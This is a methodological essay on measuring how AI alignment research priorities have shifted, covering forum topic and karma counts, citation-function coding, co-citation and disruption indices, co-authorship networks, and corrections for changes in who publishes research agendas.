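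LessWrong's staff have tried to promote topics other than AI. In 2022 they commissioned a series based on a rationality handbook and published it over a month, which directly increased the number of rationality posts. In January 2023 they gave posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling a default boost of 10 karma points in the main list. The boost affects what readers see and may also affect what people write.

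More recently, the EA Forum (2026) began scanning new posts for AI-written text and labeling them accordingly. Moderators had already been moving more low-quality posts from the front page to authors' personal blogs on the site. Researchers should include these posts in the download, mark the date of each rule change on their charts, and check whether the trend began before the change.

### Prolific authors and unequal posts

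A single account can cause a large rise in the number of posts on a topic. In *EA EDA*, "Effective altruism in Japanese" was one of the topics that grew most between the first and second halves of 2023. The account EA Japan published the most posts that year and was also among the accounts whose activity increased most. The most likely explanation is that one group translated or wrote more material, rather than that the forum's users became more interested in it.

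Counting distinct authors is a simple check. If a topic goes from 20 posts by 15 authors to 40 posts by 16, the number of posts has doubled but the number of authors has barely changed. Researchers can also recalculate the trend without the topic's most prolific author. For posts with several authors, they need every name, because a download that keeps only the first will undercount authors.

Posts also differ greatly in the amount of work behind them. LessWrong's list for December 22, 2025 includes a study of reward hacking with a reading time of 30 minutes, and a separate post containing the study's appendices with a reading time of one minute. A simple count adds two posts on reward hacking, just as it would for two full studies.

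Researchers should combine posts that are parts of a single study, and report each topic's word count as well as its number of posts. They shouldn't automatically drop posts marked as links to other sites, because some contain a full essay. One in LessWrong's list for December 2025 has a nine-minute reading time. Word counts can also mislead, since a long interview transcript may take less research than a short proof. To account for this, coders can sort a sample of posts into original research, commentary, announcements and links.

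### Karma

Karma measures how much readers liked or noticed a post, not how much research went into it. When LessWrong's list was saved, the 30-minute study of reward hacking had 15 points and its appendices had 17. A post that month called "Can Claude teach me to make coffee?" had 120 points.

The ranking of topics can depend on the measure. In *EA EDA*, AI safety ranked first by number of posts in 2023 but third by total karma and by comments, behind posts about the community and movement building. On LessWrong in 2022, the share of AI posts was higher among posts with more karma, so a study that counted only high-karma posts would have found a larger shift toward AI.

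A count of what people write should include low-karma posts but exclude spam. If researchers need a cutoff to keep the coding manageable, they should take the same top percentage of posts from each month. A fixed karma cutoff lets in more posts over time because typical scores rise. EA Forum staff acknowledged in *Follow and Filter Topics* that their fixed adjustment had not kept up with rising scores.

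Low-karma posts may also be less likely to get tags. Arepo suspects that many drop off the EA Forum's front page before anyone tags them Community. Researchers can test this by comparing the share of untagged posts at different karma levels. If the share is much higher among low-karma posts, they should sample extra low-karma posts when they check for missing tags.

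## Tracing citations from agendas to later work

Counts of papers and posts can show that work on a problem has grown, but not whether the new work builds on an older agenda. Citations give some evidence of that. If a 2024 paper on reward hacking cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the paper's problem may have come from that agenda, or the introduction may cite the agenda only because it is well known.

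To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to look at what each citation is for:

1. Collect every work that cites the agenda, using at least two citation databases, and merge the duplicates.
2. Find each mention of the agenda and save that sentence along with the ones before and after it.
3. Record what the citation does, such as giving background, motivating the work, supplying something the authors use, or criticizing the agenda.
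4. Record which of the agenda's problems it concerns, or "none" if it concerns the agenda as a whole.
5. Count the citations for each problem by year.

Some works cite an agenda several times. The invented figures below count each work once, according to its most substantial use of the agenda.

| Main role of the citation | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Background, no particular problem | 20 | 320 |
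| Motivates or supports work on reward hacking | 10 | 60 |
| Motivates or supports work on safe exploration | 10 | 8 |
| Motivates or supports work on side effects | 8 | 6 |
| Criticizes the agenda | 2 | 6 |
| All citing works | 50 | 400 |

The total has grown eightfold, but most of the growth is in background mentions. Work that builds on the agenda has grown only for reward hacking.

### Two studies of language research

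The best examples to follow for this kind of study come from natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for handling human language. Writers cite for different purposes, and *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) sorts citations into six functions: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. Two trained annotators labeled each citation, and the team then resolved their disagreements.

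Of the 1,969 citations they labeled, 1,021 were background and only 98 were motivation, even though the team had searched for extra examples of rare functions. Motivation is probably the most important function for an agenda, because an agenda more often gives readers reasons to work on a problem than a method to use. A study of one agenda may therefore find many mentions but few substantial citations.

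Jurgens and colleagues then trained a classifier and applied it to more than 134,000 citations. Its average F1 score across the six functions was 0.53. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a category's labels that are correct with the share of its true cases that the classifier finds. The best earlier system scored 0.41, and labeling everything as background scored 0.09. At this level of accuracy, a classifier can show broad trends in a whole field, but it makes too many mistakes for a curve based on a few dozen citations. Two people can code samples of up to a few hundred citations by hand instead.

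A language model can label larger sets of citations after seeing a few examples in its prompt. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) uses this approach as a baseline and tests it on 2,650 labeled sentences. A study of agendas would need a similar test on its own citations.

Jurgens and colleagues left praise and criticism out of the six functions because earlier research had found negative citations to be rare and hard to classify. Coders who study agendas should add a category for criticism and allow a citation to have a second function, since a paper can criticize an agenda while building on it. If coders can't apply six functions consistently, *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), an earlier version of the study, offers a simpler distinction between citations that are essential to understanding a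 paper's contribution and those that only position the paper among other work.

An agenda may still be influential even if a growing share of its citations are background citations. Jurgens and colleagues expected that as a field reaches consensus, authors would compare their work with fewer papers and acknowledge the rest as background. They found such a pattern in NLP. In 1991, authors compared their work with a scattered group of papers on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences), none of which received more than three such citations. By 2000, most comparisons were with a small core of parsing papers. Background citations to an alignment agenda could likewise mean that everyone now accepts its problems. Coders can check whether the citing paper works on one of those problems. If 200 of the 320 background citations in the table came from such papers, dismissing all 320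 as ceremonial would be wrong.

Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, studied the content of papers instead of their citations. They extracted the tasks, methods, datasets and metrics named in 55,366 papers from 1979 to 2022. For each task, they calculated its share of each year's papers and the average yearly change in that share. To measure how stable a task's context was, they found the five terms most closely associated with it in each of two years and calculated the Jaccard index of the two sets. If two of the five terms stay the same, the index is 0.25.

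Together, these measures can help identify an old problem that researchers now pursue with new tools. Such a problem's share of papers holds steady while its context changes. Machine translation is an example of changing tools. Pramanick and colleagues name probabilistic models as the main influence on it in 1990–2002 and transformers, the design behind today's language models, in 2018–2022.

Their causal conclusions are less convincing. The four leading influences on machine translation in 2018–2022 have scores between 0.247 and 0.252, too close to rank meaningfully. The analysis also leaves out funding and authors' affiliations, either of which could affect both the methods and the tasks researchers choose.

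### Looking for a split from the past

If language models had led alignment researchers to stop building on earlier work, a drop in citations to that work should also appear in the wider citation network. Researchers can check for this drop with three methods.

Co-citation measures how often later papers cite two works together. To allow for the fact that famous works appear together more often, researchers can divide by the geometric mean of their citation counts:

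*S* = *n*₁₂ / √(*n*₁*n*₂)

Suppose in 2025, 200 papers cite an early agenda, 300 cite a late one, and 30 cite both. Then *S* = 30/√60,000 = 0.12. This score is low if two late agendas typically score 0.50, but ordinary if they also score about 0.12. *Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) describes a method that builds a co-citation network for each of several equal periods and then merges them. After a split, early and late agendas would fall into separate clusters, with few papers citing works from both.

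Bibliographic coupling measures how many sources two papers share. The same formula applies, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ as the lengths of their reference lists. Two papers with 40 and 50 references, nine of them in common, score 9/√2,000 = 0.20. Comparing papers from 2018 and 2025 this way would exaggerate the break between them, because the earlier paper can't cite anything published after it. Comparing papers from the same year is safer, such as 2025 papers on language models and 2025 papers on reinforcement learning agents. If the two groups drew on separate literatures, they would share few sources even when they addressed the same problem.

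Researchers use main-path analysis to find the most important chain of citations through a literature. *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms* (2009) notes that most citation maps of the time showed a field only at particular moments, whereas a main path shows a sequence. Researchers count how many complete chains, from the oldest works to the newest, pass through each citation link, then follow the links with the highest counts. Suppose a method paper and a survey both cite an agenda, and five later papers cite the method paper while one cites the survey. The link between the agenda and the method paper is part of five chains and the link to the survey is part of one, so the main path goes through the method paper. If the literature had split, the path to recent work would begin with a newer paper, perhaps one on language models, and chains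 from the early agendas would end before reaching that work. But a main path leaves out smaller branches, so an older line of work may continue without appearing on it.

All three methods depend on which papers are in the network. *Scientific X-ray* (2021) defines a topic as a leading paper, the papers that cite it and the citations among them. If the leading paper is an agenda, this definition excludes papers that cite work building on the agenda but not the agenda itself, so researchers should include at least one more generation of citing papers.

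### The disruption index

The disruption index tries to capture in one number whether a work has replaced its own sources. For an agenda, the formula is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of later works that cite the agenda but none of its sources, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only its sources. The index ranges from −1 to 1. With *a* = 60, *b* = 20 and *c* = 120, it is 40/200 = 0.20. A positive value means that more works cite the agenda without its sources than with them.

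Some researchers interpret high scores as signs of a paradigm shift. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that the scores show only a change in what people cite. A paper with only three citing works can score (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, which is higher than the score of the example agenda with 80 citing works. In the data from a widely reported study, Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers with positive scores (57.5% and 56%), compared with 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest, as one possible explanation, that authors in some countries cite local works instead of international ones. Something similar could happen in alignment if newcomers cite a well-known agenda but not the older papers behind it, because they have never read them.

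*What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) reports mixed results from tests of the index on Nobel Prize-winning papers. In one study, the prizewinning papers' average score placed them in the top 2% of papers. In another, they did not differ significantly from other papers in the same journals.

The number of works that cite only the sources, *c*, can also distort the index. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 90, the index is −0.80 if *c* is 0 and −0.40 if *c* is 100. The agenda seems less dependent on its sources in the second case only because 100 more works cited the sources but not the agenda. An agenda that cites a popular machine learning paper will therefore score close to zero almost regardless of its influence. If *c* were 7,920 instead of 120 in the first example, the index would fall from 0.20 to 0.005. Leibel and Bornmann also describe a paper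 whose score rose from −0.541 to −0.176 when researchers removed one highly cited reference from its list.

Comparisons over time are particularly risky because reference lists have grown. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average paper in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. With longer lists, more works cite at least one of a paper's sources, which increases *c* and pushes scores toward zero.

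Missing references have the opposite effect. A work with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because *b* and *c* are both 0. This could easily happen to an alignment agenda that mainly cites forum posts if the database doesn't include them. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that records without references, which are more common in early years, explain the widely reported finding that science has become less disruptive since 1945.

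In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) removed all works without references and still found a decline of 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also showed that about 20% of the critics' matched data, including 456 *For Dummies* guides, was not research. They cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in young fields such as AI, which would be surprising if the index always fell for mechanical reasons.

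This is a strong answer on missing references, but the dispute over longer reference lists remains open. Park and colleagues also found a decline with a version of the index that leaves out *c*. Petersen and colleagues argue that rising self-citation and other changes bias that version too. They also object to percentiles, because most scores are so close together that a tiny change in a paper's score can greatly change its percentile. After controlling for the length of reference lists and other factors, they found a slight rise in disruptiveness from 2005 to 2015.

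Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue for a narrower interpretation, that the index measures whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference. This interpretation suits a paper that gives a new answer to an old question, but it fits agendas less well, since an agenda's most-cited reference may be a technical method that the agenda was never meant to replace.

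The index is therefore weak evidence of a shift between early and late agendas. Researchers who use it should report *a*, *b* and *c* as well as the score, and count citations over the same period of at least three years for each agenda. They should also try several versions of the index because, as *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains, there is no agreement on the best one.

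### What co-authorship adds

Co-authorship is better evidence than citation of which researchers work together, because co-authors usually have to agree on a question and a way to answer it, while people can cite each other without having met. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations overall stay within safety or within ethics. The figure is 73.5% for collaborations that involve a safety researcher and 68.2% for those that involve an ethics researcher.

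These three percentages match if the calculation leaves out every link to an author who has worked in both fields. For every 100 links between the fields, 73.5% implies about 277 links within safety and 68.2% implies about 214 within ethics, for a total of 491 out of 591 links, or 83.1%. But judging by the keywords in their papers, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) had worked in both fields. If specialists chose partners at random, about half of their links would stay within a field, so the study is good evidence that they rarely work with specialists from the other field, but it doesn't show that four-fifths of all collaborations stay within one field.

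Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors control 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With the field labels shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from the network's general shape.

Authorship can also reveal continuity that citations miss. Suppose only 10 of 100 recent papers on reward hacking cite an early agenda, but 30 have an author who published on the problem before 2020. In that case, some researchers kept working on the problem into the language-model period without citing the agenda. Authorship also misses some influence, because people can learn from work by authors they never collaborate with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network measures social separation and can't rule out an exchange of ideas.

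### Citations that are missing or count twice

Many citation databases leave out forum posts, so researchers can download the posts and search them for the agenda's title and for links to it. They should report these mentions separately from citations in papers, since linking to an agenda in a post often takes less thought than citing it in a paper.

An agenda may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a forum post, each with its own citation record. If 300 works cite the preprint, 80 cite the conference paper and 50 cite both, the correct total for those two versions is 330. Citing works may also have several versions, which should be counted as one work.

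Conference papers can appear months after the work becomes public. Pramanick and colleagues give the example of BERT, an influential language model whose paper was available as a preprint before its official publication. Dates taken from a database of conference papers will therefore place the start of BERT's influence too late.

A search for works that cite the agenda misses papers that address the same problem without citing it. To find those papers, researchers have to start from the problem. For example, they can take a random sample of papers that coders have assigned to reward hacking and check how many cite the agenda, directly or through another paper. Suppose 20 of 100 cite it directly and another 35 cite a paper that does. The indirect links may mean little, since citation networks are dense. If 30 of 100 unrelated machine learning papers from the same year also have an indirect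 link, most of the 35 indirect links could be coincidental.

A missing citation to an agenda doesn't prove that later authors found the problem independently. They may have learned about it from a colleague or a course, or considered it too familiar to cite.

### Adjusting for age and growth

Raw citation counts favor older agendas, which have had more time to collect citations, and they rise for almost everyone when a field grows. To correct for both, researchers can compare agendas at the same age and divide by the number of papers that could have cited them:

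*r*ₖ = *C*ₖ / *N*ₖ

Here *C*ₖ is the number of papers in the corpus that cite the agenda *k* years after its publication, and *N*ₖ is the number of papers in the corpus that year. Every paper counted in *C*ₖ must also be counted in *N*ₖ, so a citation from a forum post can't count if the corpus contains only conference papers.

Silva's yearly totals can serve as denominators. Suppose 40 of Silva's safety papers cite a 2018 agenda in 2020–2022, and 300 cite a 2021 agenda in 2023–2025, when each agenda is two to four years old.

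| | 2018 agenda | 2021 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Citing safety papers (invented) | 40 | 300 |
| All safety papers | 160 | 2,022 |
| Share of safety papers | 25% | 14.8% |
| All accepted papers | 23,881 | 45,409 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.17% | 0.66% |

The later agenda has more than seven times as many citations as the earlier one, but a smaller share of safety papers cite it. The share of all accepted papers that cite it is about four times as high because safety research grew so much. As with topic shares, the right total to divide by depends on whether the question is about safety research or all of machine learning.

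If reference lists also grew, the study should divide each agenda's citations by the total number of references instead of the number of papers. Suppose the average safety paper had 30 references in the first period and 45 in the second. The 2018 agenda then received 40 of 4,800 references (0.83%) and the 2021 agenda received 300 of 90,990 (0.33%). The decline is 60%, compared with 41% when measured per paper.

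Citation habits differ between subfields as well. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that knowledge now spreads faster in all five subfields it examined, and that computer vision has the greatest academic impact. A fixed three-year window may therefore capture a larger share of a recent paper's eventual citations than of an older paper's. One remedy is to divide an agenda's citations by the average for papers of the same year, type and subfield. An agenda with 90 citations in three years scores 3 if similar papers average 30. If the agenda is a survey, the comparison papers should also be surveys, because technical papers may attract citations for different reasons.

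## Correcting for who writes the agendas and why

Every method so far depends on documents that somebody chose to publish. Writing an agenda takes staff time, and few people will read one from an institution they have never heard of. The institution also needs a reason to publish, such as recruiting researchers, attracting grants or influencing regulation. The agendas available to compare therefore come mostly from institutions with the staff, reputation and motive to produce them. If the mix of those institutions changes, the average agenda changes too, even if each institution's priorities stay the same.

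### Companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company. They sorted the papers into 11 areas and judged whether work in each area would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

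| Area | Papers | Main incentives, in their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 (39%) | Makes products more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Attracts technical staff and prepares for rules on explainable decisions |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Helps satisfy regulators |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | Risks bad publicity, new regulation and legal liability |
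| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Weak, because nobody knows which developer to blame for a failure |
| Control | 0 | Weak, apart from allowing companies to use riskier models |

A company with a zero in this table may still have done relevant work. DeepMind, for example, had a team working on game theory and multiple agents, and had released a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. The search missed this work for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title without the right keywords. An earlier version of the study also left out some relevant papers because of a coding error.

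Unpublished research is a bigger problem. Companies may keep results from competitors, and Delaney and colleagues think companies are especially likely to withhold work on robustness because it could help attackers. Suppose a company completes 40 projects on robustness and 40 on interpretability, but publishes 10 on robustness and 30 on interpretability. Someone judging its priorities by counting its papers would think it cared three times as much about interpretability as about robustness.

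The paper counts are documented, but linking them to incentives is a judgment, and incentives don't always explain the counts. Interpretability had the second-highest count even though Delaney and colleagues expected it to have little effect on most customers and only indirect commercial benefits. They suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this, and credit the company with 12 of 17 interpretability papers (although their final total for the area is 19). If so, "companies" is too broad a group for this topic.

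A better test is whether incentives predict later research. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on control if outside researchers showed it was promising. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind has since endorsed the approach. That fits the prediction, but only a new count of papers could show how much the company's research changed.

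### Companies and universities

A study of companies alone can't show whether other institutions neglect the same topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers classified 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability. They used fractional counting, dividing each paper and its citations among institutions according to how many of the paper's authors each had.

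They also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords related to high-risk uses and problems that arise after a product's release. The totals below are adjusted for authorship.

| Topic | Companies (1,527 papers) | Universities (3,578 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical uses | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
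| All eight high-risk topics | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |

The overall gap is small, but the gaps on some topics are larger and run in both directions. Companies gave twice as large a share of their papers to errors, which make a product less useful, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. Commercial incentives would produce this pattern. However, the numbers are small, and a keyword search of titles and abstracts will miss some papers.

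Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial motives and on a philosophy that emphasizes existential risk. They give examples of both but don't test either, so this explanation is still conjecture. They also have a stake in the result, since they work for the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies disclose more data.

In the same dataset, companies wrote 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations, so weighting topics by citations instead of by paper count doubles the companies' influence. The citation totals are also sensitive to missing papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

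They also found that several institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that the company may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where this explanation is less plausible. Incomplete records for recent papers might explain some of the decline.

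### One company, two audiences

An institution can emphasize different things to different readers. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025 for "ethics" and related words. These words appeared in 16 of 424 web articles (3.8%) and 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). In 2024, the web articles used "ethics" seven times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times.

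Some of the gap between web articles and publications could come from length, because a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. If both used ethics terms at the same rate per word, publications would need to be only about five times as long as web articles to produce these percentages. Counting ethics terms per 1,000 words would show how much of the gap remains after accounting for length.

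Wilfley and colleagues also suggest that outside partners encourage OpenAI to discuss ethics, since two of the three publications with the most ethics terms had outside co-authors. This is weak evidence, because 13 of the 30 publications they examined closely had outside co-authors. Three of the 30 picked at random would include at least two of those 13 about 40% of the time.

Word counts cannot establish a company's motives. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in "ethics washing", or using ethical language mainly for its reputation. OpenAI's rare use of the word "ethics" is consistent with that conclusion, but the company may also discuss the same concerns under "safety" or "harm".

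Comparing a company's early papers with its later web articles can distort a study of change. Relying on the company's own labels is also risky. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used an ethics term in the text. OpenAI also changed the tag on one article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety" after publication. A count based on the tags would then include one fewer alignment article, although the text was still there.

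### Funders

Funders influence agendas most visibly through their calls for proposals. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include several leading AI companies. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, so research in agent foundations did not clearly fit any of its topics. Philanthropic funders choose topics too. O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 call in which Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas.

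One large funder can affect much of the literature. The AI Safety Research Tracker found Open Philanthropy credited in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, compared with ten for the next most credited philanthropic funder. Those 120 papers are about 5% of the papers whose full text the Tracker could retrieve, and 20% of those linked to any safety organization or funder on its list. An acknowledgment doesn't show whether the funder suggested the topic or supported work that the researchers would have done anyway.

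Companies also fund outsiders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a program that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI named priority areas such as safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of agents, and said it preferred empirically grounded work. Fellows have to produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It is still unknown whether OpenAI's preferences change what fellows study, since some may have applied because they already worked on those topics.

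Claims about funders' deeper motives are more speculative. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the wealth of major safety funders depends heavily on the AI industry. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that they avoid research that might hurt the industry.

Lack of time may matter as much as motive. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) reports that recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, had too little time to investigate every promising application and had to rely on heuristics. This plausibly favors familiar organizations and topics, but rushed decisions don't always exclude theory, since thezvi's list has a section for groups working on mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations.

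### Governments, universities and nonprofits

Governments have put much of their effort into evaluations. Delaney and colleagues report that British and American safety institutes were working on them by 2024, and that the EU's AI Act requires them for some general-purpose models. A government agenda is likely to include work that helps officials write or enforce rules, and may leave out foundational work with no immediate use. But a British government agency committed £59 million to a program on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, an area in which companies had published very little.

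Academics need topics that lead to papers and don't require a company's largest models. Delaney and colleagues argue that interpretability suits universities for both reasons. Academics also lack access to usage logs and internal incident reports, so their agendas may give less space to problems that can't be studied without them. The effect on agendas is an inference, because no study described here measured it.

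Nonprofits can work on problems that offer companies little profit. Redwood Research, for example, developed the research on control with support from several philanthropic funders. A nonprofit that depends on donations also has a reason to present its chosen problem as urgent and neglected, though this too is conjecture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved away from agent foundations after becoming pessimistic that the work would produce significant results in time. A correction for authorship should keep changes like this one, because the institution really did revise its priorities.

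### How a new mix of authors changes the average

Suppose 20 nonprofits and 20 companies work on alignment in both an early and a late period. A nonprofit gives 50% of its problem list to theory, and a company gives 10%. In the early period, 16 nonprofits and 4 companies publish lists, so nonprofits write 80% of them. Theory's average share is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

In the late period, 6 nonprofits and 14 companies publish, so nonprofits write 30% of the lists:

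0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%

Theory appears to have lost almost half its share, although no institution has changed its priorities. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is counted.

A simple formula separates this effect from real changes of view. Let *wᵢ* be the share of early lists that come from group *i*, and *pᵢ* the average share of those lists that goes to the topic. With *w′ᵢ* and *p′ᵢ* for the late period, the total change is

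Σ (*w′ᵢ* − *wᵢ*)(*pᵢ* + *p′ᵢ*)/2 + Σ (*p′ᵢ* − *pᵢ*)(*wᵢ* + *w′ᵢ*)/2

The first sum is the between-group part, which comes from the new mix of authors. The second is the within-group part, which comes from institutions of the same type giving the topic more or less space. Demographers call this split a Kitagawa decomposition.

In the table, companies always give 10% to theory, and only the nonprofits' late lists vary.

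| | Nonprofits stay at 50% | Nonprofits fall to 40% | Nonprofits rise to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early average | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Late average | 22% | 19% | 25% |
| Change between groups | −20 points | −17.5 points | −22.5 points |
| Change within groups | 0 | −5.5 points | +5.5 points |

In the last column, theory's average share falls by 17 points even though the only institutions that changed their lists moved toward theory. Someone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that those institutions had moved away from it.

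The formula averages the two periods' weights by convention. In the middle column, the within-group part would be 8 points with the early weights and 3 with the late ones. Researchers should report this range if it is wide enough to affect the conclusion.

### Evidence that the mix has changed

The Tracker's data suggest that the authorship of safety papers has changed a great deal. Its compilers searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. They found at least one of these names in 5 of 9 safety papers from 2019 (56%) and in 150 of 954 from 2026 (16%). The 2019 sample is so small that its 95% interval runs from 27% to 81%, but even the lower end is well above the 2026 figure.

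The number of papers connected to the listed organizations grew thirtyfold, so these organizations didn't withdraw. Their share fell because the number of papers without a connection grew much faster, from 4 to 804. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the fall. The list may also leave out newer organizations, which is a more serious concern because it would make the fall look larger than it was.

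A change of this size could produce a trend by itself. Suppose a topic accounts for 20% of the papers with a connection and 5% of the others in both years. Its overall share would still fall from 13% to 7%. The Tracker's data are public, so researchers could do this calculation with the real topics.

The rule for assigning papers to institutions also affects the result. Google DeepMind led 42 of the Tracker's safety papers but had at least one author on 107. Counting every paper with a DeepMind author as company research would make companies' share of the field look much larger than counting only company-led papers.

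These figures describe conference papers. No comparable count of agendas seems to exist, so researchers studying agendas have to record the authors' institutions themselves.

### Comparing similar authors

The most direct remedy is to report results separately for each type of institution (stratification). If theory declines among companies, universities and nonprofits alike, a change in the mix of institutions can't fully explain the decline. But this method needs many documents. If eight agendas are spread evenly over four types of institution and two periods, each type has only one agenda per period, so a difference between two authors looks like a change over time.

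Stratifying also requires a rule for unclear cases. An OpenAI fellow might come from a university, receive a stipend from OpenAI and work in an office run by Constellation, a nonprofit. Coders could assign the fellow's agenda to any of the three groups. They should record the employer and the funder separately and check whether the result depends on which they use.

If readers want a single figure, researchers can give each group the same weight in both periods. With equal weights for nonprofits and companies, theory's combined share in the first example is 30% both times. If nonprofits cut theory to 40%, the combined share falls to 25%. But this method counts a group with one list as much as a group with 20. If that one list gives theory 20 points more than its predecessor did, that single document raises the average by 10 points. Equal weights also ignore which groups publish most, so the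 figure doesn't describe the field as it is.

A matched comparison uses only authors or organizations that published in both periods. Suppose theory's share falls by 20 points across all lists, but by only 2 points among the six organizations that published both an early and a late list. Most of the fall comes from organizations that entered or left the sample. If all six had moved in the same direction, a sign test would give a *p*-value of 0.03, since chance would produce that result in 2 of 64 cases. With five organizations, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.06.

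Matching introduces its own selection bias because it leaves out everyone who stopped publishing. If groups that specialized in theory closed, the remaining groups could show stable priorities even though much of the theoretical work had disappeared. Researchers should list the organizations that stopped publishing and find out why they did.

An organization can also keep its name while its staff and purpose change. Strauss and colleagues describe Google DeepMind as shifting from pure research toward developing Gemini, the company's main AI product. Matching individuals avoids this problem but creates another, because people change employers. Jan Leike co-led a safety team at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, planning to continue research on using AI to assist safety work. A comparison by organization might record a loss for OpenAI and a gain for Anthropic, while a comparison by person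 would show continuity. Both comparisons are worth making where the data allow.

### Checking against expert surveys

Another remedy is to compare the agendas with a source whose authors had different incentives. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

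O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance) and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress (tractability). They multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score.

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Multi-agent security ranked eighth and control fifteenth, although Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on either subject. That supports the view that the companies' published papers are a poor guide to what researchers consider important. However, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was behind both studies, so they are not fully independent.

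The exact ranks are much less reliable. The survey let respondents choose areas they knew, so most areas had only a few ratings, and 29 had too few to rank. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise score would have dropped from 21.25 to 19.83 and its rank from first to third. Respondents may also have favored the fields they work in.

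The survey's design limits what it can check:

- O'Brien and colleagues drew their initial list of areas largely from *Foundational Challenges*, so the survey can't independently confirm that Anwar and colleagues chose the right problems.
- They invited mainly people who had written papers cited as examples of those areas, which left little chance to hear from researchers whose topics were missing.
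- They acknowledge that asking about $10 million over two years disadvantages work that needs more time or money.
- The theoretical topics near the bottom were about the mathematics of training neural networks. The low scores therefore say little about agent foundations.

A single survey also can't show change. To measure change, researchers would need to ask the same questions in a later year and weight the answers so that each type of respondent counts equally in both years.

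### Checking against fellowship projects

Another check is to compare the agendas with the fellowship projects that Garg collected from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. If a topic appears in many agendas but few projects, its supporters may have trouble finding mentors, or the work may not suit a beginner with only a few months.

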